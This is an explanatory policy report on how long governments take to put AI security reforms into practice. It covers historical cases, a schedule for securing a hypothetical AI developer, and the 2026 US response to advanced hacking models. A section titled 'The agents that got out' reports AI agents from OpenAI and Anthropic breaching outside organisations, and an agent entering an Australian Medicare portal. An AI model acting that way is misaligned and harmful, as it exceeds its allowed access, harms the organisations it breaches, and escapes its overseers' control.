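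If the allegations are true, classifying the conversations in that room would not have revealed the recording device, though it might have led to a more serious charge. The room had no security camera when somebody installed the device. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reported that the engineer allegedly had no permission to enter the room. A door that opened only for authorised staff, a ban on personal electronics, a camera and regular searches would each have made such a plan harder.

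A company can install a lock and a camera in a day, but it takes much longer to identify every room where people discuss secrets, equip all of them and persuade busy staff to follow the rules. Security that focuses on model weights also doesn't stop someone from learning about a new training method by overhearing researchers explain it.

A vetting rule that admitted only cleared citizens would probably have kept the accused employee, a foreign national, out of the secret work. It would also have excluded every other foreign researcher at the company, though almost none of them are under suspicion, and a disloyal citizen with a clean record might still have passed.

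### A schedule for 3,000 people

The following schedule is for an imaginary developer that employs 3,000 people and makes its whole research programme secret. It assumes that 2,400 employees are citizens and apply for Top Secret clearances. If 98% succeed, about 2,350 can stay on the programme and 650 have to leave. The schedule also assumes, optimistically, that the extra applications do not slow the vetting system, and that the company can use its existing data centres.

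| Step | Months from the decision | Basis for the duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree terms and prepare the company's application | 0 to 3 | Assumption |
| Clear the company and reduce foreign influence | 3 to 5.5 | Official targets of 30 and 45 days |
| Define what is secret and plan the reorganisation | 3 to 6 | Assumption |
| Clear the staff | 5.5 to 13.5 | Official average of 243 days |
| Build secure offices | 6 to 18 | Assumption |
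| Accredit the offices | 18 to between 30 and 36 | Contractors' range of 12 to 18 months |
| Authorise the computers | 2 months after that | Official average of 64 days |
| Find and fix early faults | 6 months after that | Assumption |

The work takes between 38 and 44 months. If the company and the government made the decision in December 2026, they would finish between February and August 2030.

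While builders work on the offices, the company can clear and train its staff, move foreign researchers to other projects, hire replacements and set up its auditing. Other steps have to happen in order, and these determine the total time. The parties must agree what is secret before anyone can define the secure area, and officials can accredit a room only after it is built. The schedule also assumes that officials authorise the computers only once they are installed in an accredited room.

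Clearing the staff does not add to the delay. Even if vetting took twice as long as it does now, the average employee would have a clearance more than eight months before the rooms were ready. So if DCSA cut the average from 243 days to the government's target of 75, the developer would not finish any earlier. Reducing accreditation to three months, however, would save 9 to 15 months.

The assumption about data centres matters even more. If the company needed a new one and building it took three years, instead of the one year allowed for the offices, everything after construction would happen two years later. The total would then be 62 to 68 months, or more than five years.

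Security would improve along the way. The company could restrict access to its weights within weeks, and the government could let some work continue under temporary protections. These early measures might be enough against criminals or a careless employee. But a foreign intelligence service would look for whatever remained unprotected, so the later steps matter most for stopping one.

### What changes with only 200 people inside

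Suppose the company puts only 200 people on the secret project, all of them citizens, and the government lends them rooms it has already accredited. The first steps take the same time. The staff get their clearances after 13.5 months on average, and officials can authorise the computers while they wait. Fixing early faults takes another six months, so the project is finished in about 20 months, roughly half the time the whole company would need.

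Vetting now determines the finishing date. If clearances took 75 days, the project would be ready after 14 months. The company could also choose people who already hold clearances, and some of them might start almost as soon as the company had its own clearance.

Borrowing rooms saves more time than having a smaller staff. If the 200 people needed a new building, construction might take six months instead of twelve, but accreditation could still take 12 to 18 months. They would then finish after 32 to 38 months, only half a year before the full company. A government that wants to be able to act quickly would therefore gain a lot by keeping spare accredited space near the main AI laboratories.

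A small project also protects less. The other 2,800 employees still know how the company trains its models, and the weights are still in an ordinary data centre unless the company moves them. The commenter thought a very small secret group would have little influence over the rest of the organisation and would struggle to maintain even its own security. Twenty months might be enough to protect a new method that only those 200 people know, or the results of a dangerous test, but it would not be enough to protect a model that thousands of employees use every day.

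## How long did past security reforms take?

The schedule for the imaginary AI developer combines official averages with assumptions. Such schedules usually leave out unforeseen events, but the time that past reforms took includes the effects of those events. Each of the seven cases below has two periods. The first runs from the event that prompted the reform to the legal act that ordered it (a law, a presidential order or a minister's direction). The second runs from that act until the new arrangement worked in practice. The second period is harder to measure because people disagree about what counts as working, and in several cases its end date shifts by years depending on the evidence used.

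### The Manhattan Project

In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States proposed that scientists stop publishing papers on uranium fission. Their American colleagues mostly refused until war broke out in Europe that September. By June 1940, nine months later, the government's uranium research came under rules that required clearances for all employees, classified sensitive material and strictly limited what people were told to what they needed for their own work.

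According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, this modest system was adequate until 1942, when the project began to hire tens of thousands of people and the Army took it over. The Army created a security section that summer, added an intelligence section in February 1943 and merged the two in July. It then put the project's counterintelligence agents, who had worked from the Pentagon, under the project's own command. In February 1944, security became a full division in the district engineer's office. That was 44 months after the first binding rules and 20 months after the Army began building its own system.

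The system kept out German and Japanese spies, but Soviet spies got in. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Department of Energy, Soviet intelligence heard about the idea of an Allied bomb in September 1941, before the Army's project existed. Secrecy also tipped off a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, who noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly become scarce and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him.

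Agents caught several Soviet sources at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. They missed Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who all passed secrets from Los Alamos, the bomb design laboratory, after the security division had reached its final form. OSTI estimates that espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, and considers it unlikely that anyone could have prevented the spying.

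The project's own records would not have revealed this failure. A busy security office can look successful while missing its most important opponents. The project's official history counted more than 1,500 leak investigations and about 100 suspected espionage cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The same history praised the skill of the project's investigators, according to the Federation's *Atom Bomb Espionage*.

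Secrecy also slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier if compartmentalisation had not separated people who each knew part of the answer. He was a fierce critic of the system and nobody can check his figure, but if he was right, secrecy delayed the American bomb by at least as long as the low estimate of how much spying sped up the Soviet one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, put speed ahead of security when they conflicted. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, despite a security officer's warning that Oppenheimer might still have Communist connections.

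### The Department of Homeland Security

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress took 14 months to pass the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. In March 2003, the department absorbed most of its 22 agencies, with more than 170,000 employees, but the agencies still had different computers, budgets and habits. When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in August 2005, the federal response was slow and confused, although disaster relief was one of the department's main jobs.

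GAO placed the department's transformation on its list of high-risk government programmes in January 2003. It narrowed that entry in February 2013, when it found that the department had made considerable progress in turning its agencies into one organisation. By this measure, the reform took 123 months from law to working practice. The measure relies on GAO's judgement of the department's management, because nobody can count the attacks that better organisation prevented.

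Parts of the Department of Homeland Security's reform are still unfinished. Its replacement for an old fingerprint and face database was due to start working in December 2018, but a government notice on 8 October 2026 still described the new system as under development, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric overhaul remains tied to Thales as HART deadline passes* (2026).

Airport screening changed much faster. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, Congress ordered the government to put federal screeners in commercial airports within a year. The new agency had a single task and a fixed deadline, which it met. But hiring the screeners on time did not ensure they could find hidden weapons. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

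### US Cyber Command

In October 2008 officials discovered malicious software on the American military's classified networks. Defence Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command eight months later, in June 2009. Its headquarters declared itself fully operational in October 2010, but it still needed trained units. The command worked out the structure of its main force only in 2013 and announced plans for 133 teams in 2015, according to MeriTalk's *Cyber Mission Force at Full Power What Now*.

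All 133 teams reached full capability in May 2018, 107 months after Gates's 2009 order. U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber Mission Force achieves Full Operational Capability* (2018) describes this as early because the target was the end of that September. Bertuca (2018), in *U.S. military cyber teams fully operational*, counts from 2013 and reports that the teams took five years to build. Counting from 2009 better measures how long such a force takes to create, because it includes the years spent working out what to build.

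The evidence that the teams worked is fairly good. Each needed an approved plan of operation and a high percentage of qualified staff, and had to perform its mission under stress in simulated conditions (Iriarte 2018, *Full operational capability achieved by Cyber Mission Force*). Some were useful well before 2018. In November 2016 American cyber forces disrupted the Islamic State's online propaganda. But officials had warned that the earlier milestone, initial capability, did not measure readiness for combat (European Security, *All Cyber Mission Force Teams Achieve Initial Operating Capability*). In March 2019 GAO reported that many of the 133 teams no longer had all the trained people they needed. Other employers want the same people, so a force like this can become less ready after it is complete.

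### The insider-threat order and Edward Snowden

In the summer of 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of military documents that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had copied from a classified network. Fifteen months later, in October 2011, President Obama signed an order requiring agencies to look for employees who might misuse their access and to improve security on classified networks. The administration issued minimum standards in November 2012.

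Newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents in June 2013, 20 months after the order. Snowden had been a contractor at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii. That October, Reuters reported that the agency had not installed its newest anti-leak software there because the site lacked the network capacity to run it. Nobody can show that the software would have stopped him, but well over a year after the order, an agency with more experience of secrecy than almost any other still had not installed it at every site.

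Snowden's leak led to another round of measures, which were also slow. In August 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had still not consistently locked its server racks or effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its systems. The same month, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another contractor, who had taken classified material home for about two decades. The second period therefore lasted at least 58 months, and probably longer.

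### Personnel vetting after the 2015 theft

In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most background checks. They compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people. In September 2016, 15 months after the first announcement, President Obama made the Pentagon responsible for the new computer systems used for vetting.

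The Pentagon expected to finish the new system in 2019. According to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, the Pentagon missed that target and the following ones, and paused the project in early 2024. It then decided to modernise the old systems instead of building everything afresh. It now hopes to finish that work in September 2027 and switch off the old equipment during the following year. By September 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running.

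In March 2018 the government also began Trusted Workforce 2.0, a wider reform of how it vets personnel. According to GAO, officials completed the main policies in July 2024, more than six years later. The reform was due to end in September 2026, but officials have moved the date to September 2028.

Czyz partly blames poor scheduling. The managers had not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, and they argued that identifying them would misrepresent their flexible way of working. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* quotes a different explanation from Justin Overbaugh, then acting head of DCSA, who said the agency had tried to take on more and more missions until it failed at its main one. Both explanations are plausible, and neither has much to do with technology.

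Some parts of the reform worked years before the rest. The first phase reduced a backlog of investigations from a peak of about 725,000 cases in 2018 to about 200,000 by early 2020, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). According to GAO's *Federal Workforce*, the council also says that agencies have enrolled all national security staff in continuous vetting, which replaces periodic rechecks with automated record searches.

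Official forecasts for the rest have been unreliable. In January 2025 the Performance Accountability Council expected agencies to finish enrolling people in positions of public trust that do not involve national security by October 2025, but 54% of them were enrolled in the spring quarter of 2026. That quarter the council rated progress on managing risk as "poor" and progress on the reform's other three goals as "fair". It plans to cover everyone by September 2028.

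Enrolling people in continuous vetting does not show that it catches spies. The searches produced about 30,000 alerts a quarter in fiscal year 2023 and more than 100,000 in the spring quarter of 2025. In September 2026 contractors were still asking for data on how officials resolve the alerts, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). The overhaul was still unfinished in December 2026, 123 months after Obama's order.

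### Huawei equipment in British networks

In May 2020 the United States restricted the supply of chips to Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. British officials decided they could no longer be confident in the security of its future products. In July ministers announced that operators must remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

The legal work took longer. Parliament granted the necessary powers in November 2021, and ministers issued binding directions to 35 operators in October 2022, 29 months after the American restrictions. Operators could plan replacements before the directions, so the legal and practical work overlapped. If they meet the 2027 deadline, they will finish 62 months after the directions, and 50 of those months had passed by December 2026.

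Ministers gave the operators more than seven years from the announcement to replace the equipment, because moving faster would have cost more and risked interrupting phone service. In some respects this should be an easy case, since the operators know what equipment they have and where it is, and don't have to look for hidden spies. A government that told AI companies to replace foreign components in their data centres would also have to weigh speed against cost and disruption.

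### Why Operation Warp Speed was fast

The US government declared COVID-19 a public health emergency in January 2020. Four months later, it launched Operation Warp Speed, a partnership with companies to develop, manufacture and distribute vaccines. The first Americans outside the trials received a vaccine that December, and by late May 2021, 12 months after the launch, half of all adults were fully vaccinated. The evidence for vaccination was also unusually strong, since a trial with more than 40,000 people had found that the Pfizer vaccine prevented about 95% of cases.

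Congress provided nearly $10 billion at the start, which let companies manufacture doses while they were still testing whether a vaccine worked. These steps normally happen one after the other. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have thrown its doses away.

Scientists had also done much of the research already, so the 12 months leave out years of preparation. They had spent decades on the messenger RNA method that two of the vaccines used, and had learned from work on related coronaviruses which protein to target. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, two months before Operation Warp Speed began.

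Purchase guarantees also removed the risk that an authorised vaccine would have no buyer. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised them. Pfizer took no government money to develop its vaccine, so the programme helped it mainly by guaranteeing a customer. Everybody also had the same goal, a vaccine that prevented the disease, and a trial could test for that by counting who fell ill.

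A security reform could share some of these advantages. A government could pay for extra vetting officials, though they take time to train, and for secure rooms before they are needed. Existing science would help with ordinary measures such as clearances and isolated networks, but engineers still have to invent some of the protections that would keep a determined foreign state away from model weights. Purchase guarantees look more promising. A government could promise to rent secure data centre space once it passed inspection, so builders could start before any AI company had agreed to use it.

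The single goal is the hardest to copy, because no trial can show that a laboratory contains no spies. Los Alamos would have seemed secure to its own investigators in 1945. The nearest substitute is hiring skilled people to try to break in and counting how often they succeed, but this tests only the attacks they think of.

In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes a version of the programme to build an AI that compresses ten years of AI research into one. He thinks it could succeed within a year. One of its tasks would be protection from foreign spies. Such a programme would leave less time for security reforms, and its managers might put speed first, as Groves did.

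### The seven cases together

The table counts whole calendar months. For reforms that are still under way, it counts up to December 2026.

| Case | Trigger to legal act | Legal act to working practice | Evidence that it worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project secrecy | 9 months | 44 months | Kept out German and Japanese spies, missed Soviet ones |
| Department of Homeland Security | 14 months | 123 months | GAO found considerable progress in joining its agencies |
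| US Cyber Command | 8 months | 107 months | Teams passed tests in simulated conditions |
| Insider-threat order | 15 months | At least 58 months | Weak, since auditors still found gaps in 2016 |
| Personnel vetting | 15 months | More than 123 months | Partial: smaller backlog and continuous vetting of national security staff |
| Huawei removal (UK) | 29 months | More than 50 months | Unfinished, due in December 2027 |
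| Operation Warp Speed | 4 months | 12 months | Large trials, then mass vaccination |
| **Median** | **14 months** | **At least 58 months** | |

The second median is a minimum because three of the seven durations are minimums. Only Operation Warp Speed went from legal act to working practice within the year and a half that Chan and colleagues calculate AI research would take to reach ten times its present pace.

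The second median falls sharply, to 20 months, under a more generous standard. This standard starts the Manhattan Project's second period with the Army's system in June 1942, and counts the Department of Homeland Security as finished when its agencies merged and Cyber Command as finished when its headquarters declared itself operational. The shorter figure may be better for a government that only needs someone in charge with a budget and a way to communicate, but the longer one is more relevant to keeping a foreign intelligence service away from model weights.

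### Why the sample may mislead

All these reforms are well known, and most followed a crisis. The sample leaves out reforms that legislators rejected or forgot, so the median of 14 months probably understates how long lawmaking takes. In early 2001, a national commission led by Gary Hart and Warren Rudman recommended a homeland security agency, but Congress did not create one until after the September 11 attacks. A government trying to prepare for superhuman AI before a disaster would be in a position more like the commission's than that of Congress in 2002.

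The cases may instead overstate the length of the second period, because small changes that work within weeks rarely become famous and merging 22 agencies is a much bigger job than protecting one laboratory. Six of the seven cases are American. A country with fewer agencies or a government that can pass laws more easily might reform faster, although the British case shows no sign of this.

Wartime governments can also impose restrictions that peacetime ones usually can't. When the Army suspected scientists at Berkeley of spying, it drafted some of them and posted them away from secret work. It put scientists at Los Alamos behind barbed wire, and many accepted this because they feared a German bomb. Today, an AI researcher who dislikes the rules can resign and join a competitor. Without a war, a similar secrecy system might take longer than 44 months or lose more of its staff.

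None of these reforms had AI to help. DCSA now uses AI for small decisions, which it then passes to a human. The agency says this has cut parts of background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Better AI might also write rules, test software and find gaps in a schedule. It would help less with putting up buildings or persuading agencies to give up power, and the delays in vetting came partly from managers who took on too much.

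AI could also help opponents. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that defence planners have relied on weapons and science developing at compatible speeds. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, while AI has already produced some scientific results decades earlier than past trends suggested. If AI halved the time a reform took but made the threat arrive in a quarter of the time, the government would have less time relative to what the reform required.

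Generous and colleagues compare the changes they expect with those of the early nuclear age, when governments developed deterrence, arms control, missile defences and much larger research programmes. Together, those changes were far larger than any single reform in the table. If AI requires change on that scale, even the longer median would be too short.

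## How quickly did governments respond to the AI of 2026?

Most of the reforms in the historical sample followed an attack, a leak or a theft, but in 2026 governments had to respond to AI itself. Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model on 7 April, and eight weeks later President Trump signed an executive order on AI models that have advanced hacking abilities. By early December the US government also had a classified hacking test, an unpublished framework for reviewing new models, a clearinghouse for software flaws and several task forces, but it is hard to tell how many of these work.

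### April and May

The agencies that already had technical staff moved first. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos by 19 April, within 12 days of the model's announcement. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had insisted on exceptions. British intelligence also had access to Mythos by then, through the UK's AI Security Institute.

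Other agencies had to wait for access to the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and advises hospitals, utilities and local governments. It still had no access in late April, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), although the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre did. CISA has the most outside defenders to help, but it was still waiting at least nine days after the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks, had begun using the model.

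In May General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, sent an internal email announcing a joint task force to work out how the two organisations can safely run commercial AI models on their most classified networks. According to The Decoder, citing Politico, the immediate reason was that AI had begun to find security flaws faster than the best human hackers. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise. Rudd could create the task force in a day, but every model still has to pass security checks before it can run on those networks.

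The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a head start, because the government had spent more than two years building it. Its predecessor had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. That month it signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But in the weeks after Mythos appeared, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing and whether another agency should lead it, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order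 could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He said he disliked aspects of the order, and several technology executives had reportedly objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

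An earlier version of the executive order asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for 90 days. The final order reduced this to at most 30 days, leaving government testers no more than a third of the original time. In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, former White House adviser David Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could fit 30 days into their normal preparations without delaying a release.

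The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has one part on defending networks and another on testing models. The tasks on networks mostly had to be complete within 30 days, by 2 July:

- The Pentagon and the committee that oversees national security systems had to give priority to the cyber defence of their networks.
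- CISA had to issue binding instructions for civilian agencies and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI tools for defence.
- The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs.

Under the part on testing, the agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark (a set of secret tests that measure how well a model can hack) and to choose the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

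The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Participation is voluntary, but the NSA could designate a model as covered even if its developer refused to take part, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The developer could not see or contest the classified benchmark, though it could still refuse to hand over the model.

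The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could miss important models if a major developer declined to join or if officials set the criteria too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provided no new money.

The narrow subject of the tests matters more to a government worried about superhuman AI. A model that could automate AI research would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The 30 days are also tied to release, but companies use their newest systems internally first. A developer may consult the government earlier, but it can run a model inside the company for months without telling anyone.

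### Which deadlines did the agencies meet?

The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administration launched Gold Eagle Initiative, implementing AI cybersecurity clearinghouse rules*. Companies need legal protection before they will share details of their weaknesses. When Gold Eagle opened, the main law that protected them was authorised only until 30 September, 11 weeks later, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explained. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the following year.

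A launch is also weak evidence that repairs reach the organisations that need them. Tonya Ugoretz, a former FBI cyber executive, told Federal News Network that the clearinghouse could flood organisations with technical findings they lack the staff to act on. She suggested judging it by whether organisations without access to frontier AI become measurably harder to attack, a test that would take far longer than six weeks.

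It was hard to tell whether the agencies met the first two July deadlines. The order asked the Pentagon and the national security committee to "prioritize" cyber defence by taking "appropriate and expeditious action". That instruction had no obvious end point, and an agency could meet the deadline by issuing a memo.

The White House said that the agencies had completed the testing framework by 1 August but would not describe its contents, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government has also kept the framework private, although it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials briefed the leading AI companies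 on 4 August and that those that attended agreed to the arrangement.

The government may have moved quickly partly because it had little to invent. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, people familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble the evaluations that the government was already carrying out. If they were right, the agencies had 60 days to write down and extend an existing practice.

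The framework also excludes open models, which is a large gap. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it does not clearly define "state of the art", according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The day the White House told developers about this exclusion, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Open models usually trail closed ones by a few months, so the testers would probably see a dangerous ability in a closed model first, but they might not know which open model later acquired it, or when.

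### What was the NSA running by August?

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part in the early-access programme or whether any had provided an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. His remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational. Defense One (2026) reported that the agency was still helping to implement the order in September.

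The NSA had made more progress at using AI itself. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, and evaluating whether it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This was far from routine use, but it is better evidence of a working capacity than a completed framework document. The agency also didn't need an order to start, since it had begun using the model in April.

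Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. This was probably the case the Congressional Research Service mentioned, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The government could therefore use its older powers to act quickly and forcefully, even though its new order was voluntary, but it does not seem to have ensured that its own analysts could keep working.

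### Fewer public tests

Public testing shrank while secret testing grew. In May the Commerce Department announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the details later disappeared from its website, according to Rozen, Acharya and Shakil (2026). In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre continue (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He pointed out that the centre's reports had compared Chinese models with American ones and warned companies about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

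Secrecy about the framework left allies, researchers and companies outside the process guessing how the government would use it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported that, by early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, told Federal News Network that classified tests and nondisclosure rules would delay getting the models to the people who could use them for defence.

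The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers might otherwise train their models to pass. That is a weaker reason to withhold the results, because the government could publish a score, or just the month in which a model first crossed the threshold, without revealing the questions.

In October, Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, published a public test called DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised the danger, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. DualChem was the first benchmark from a partnership that Scale and the government's testing centre announced in February 2025. One well-defined test therefore took 20 months to reach the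 public, ten times as long as the order allowed for the classified benchmark.

### The agents that got out

The June order was mainly about criminals and foreign states that might use AI to attack American systems. But it emerged that summer that AI companies' own agents had breached other organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that went back to April.

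The White House finalised its hacking tests only days after the two companies' disclosures, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). The tests measure what a model can do, so they would help officials judge how much damage an escaped agent might cause, but they would not show that one had escaped.

Governments could learn of such incidents months after they happened. In June an AI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government was not informed until September. For about three months, it could not investigate, warn other agencies or check whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. Such delays lengthen the response to an incident, however quickly an agency can repair the system once it knows.

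On 16 October the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, issued ten practices for handling AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies recommend that developers watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. The guidance came three months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for three agencies, and it drew on existing advice for ordinary cyber incidents and a workshop in May. But the practices are voluntary, so they don't prevent a developer from keeping quiet for another three months.

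### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, as some of the industry's leaders were calling for slower development, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the commitment to self-policing "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The companies could sign within a day because the Accord created no legal duty that a court could enforce. What the auditors find depends on what the companies let them see, and the Accord gives the government no way to require more access.

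Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its head is Jay Clayton, a lawyer with no background in the technology industry who became Director of National Intelligence in August. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the government's personnel office, and the force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

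Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reported that the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the federal government should play. Having the intelligence chief in charge might help, because he can ask the agencies directly what they know. But if the 120 days run from the force's announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, so the White House will still be deciding what its role should be 300 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the model that prompted the debate.

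The Justice Department followed with its own Super Intelligence Task Force, to coordinate investigations and prosecutions. The attorney general created it in a memo of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that it replaced an AI task force announced only in January and took over its staff and open cases. Keeping the staff and cases together makes sense, but renaming a task force does not give it more investigators. CAISI also got a new name in the autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

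### Protection of AI secrets

Protecting model weights and training methods has the earliest deadline, and the government had made little visible progress on it. In a memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies improve the security of data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Six months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, which is too low to keep out the most capable states. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). But it is consistent with the other public evidence, including the recording device that OpenAI found in a conference room that autumn. It is also consistent with the schedule for a hypothetical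 developer, in which six months is barely enough to agree terms and clear the company itself.

### The year in one table

| Event | Official response | What had publicly been shown to work by early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic announces Mythos, 7 April | The NSA and Britain have access by 19 April | Experimental use by the NSA |
| AI starts to beat the best hackers at finding flaws, spring | Cyber Command and NSA task force, May | Nothing |
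| Concern about Mythos and similar models | Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Depends on the clearinghouse and testing framework below |
| Deadline for the clearinghouse, 2 July | Gold Eagle announced, 14 July | It opened, but its effect on security is unknown |
| Deadline for the hacking test and framework, 1 August | Complete on time, according to the White House | Companies agreed to take part, but no public evidence of an early-access test under it |
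| Agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, June | The government learns of it in September | A notification, about three months late |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Ten voluntary practices for developers, 16 October | Guidance exists, but compliance is unknown |
| Growing public concern about AI | White House Accord, 29 September | Six signatures, no legal duty |
| The Accord | Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Report due around 1 February 2027 |

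Measured the same way as the historical cases, the time from the trigger (Mythos) to the legal act (the June order) was less than two months. The median in the historical sample was 14 months, and even Operation Warp Speed took four. The speed of the order is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the order made few demands on anyone outside the government and needed no vote in Congress. Putting it into practice had already taken six months by December, and nobody outside the government could say whether that work was finished, because the relevant evidence is classified.

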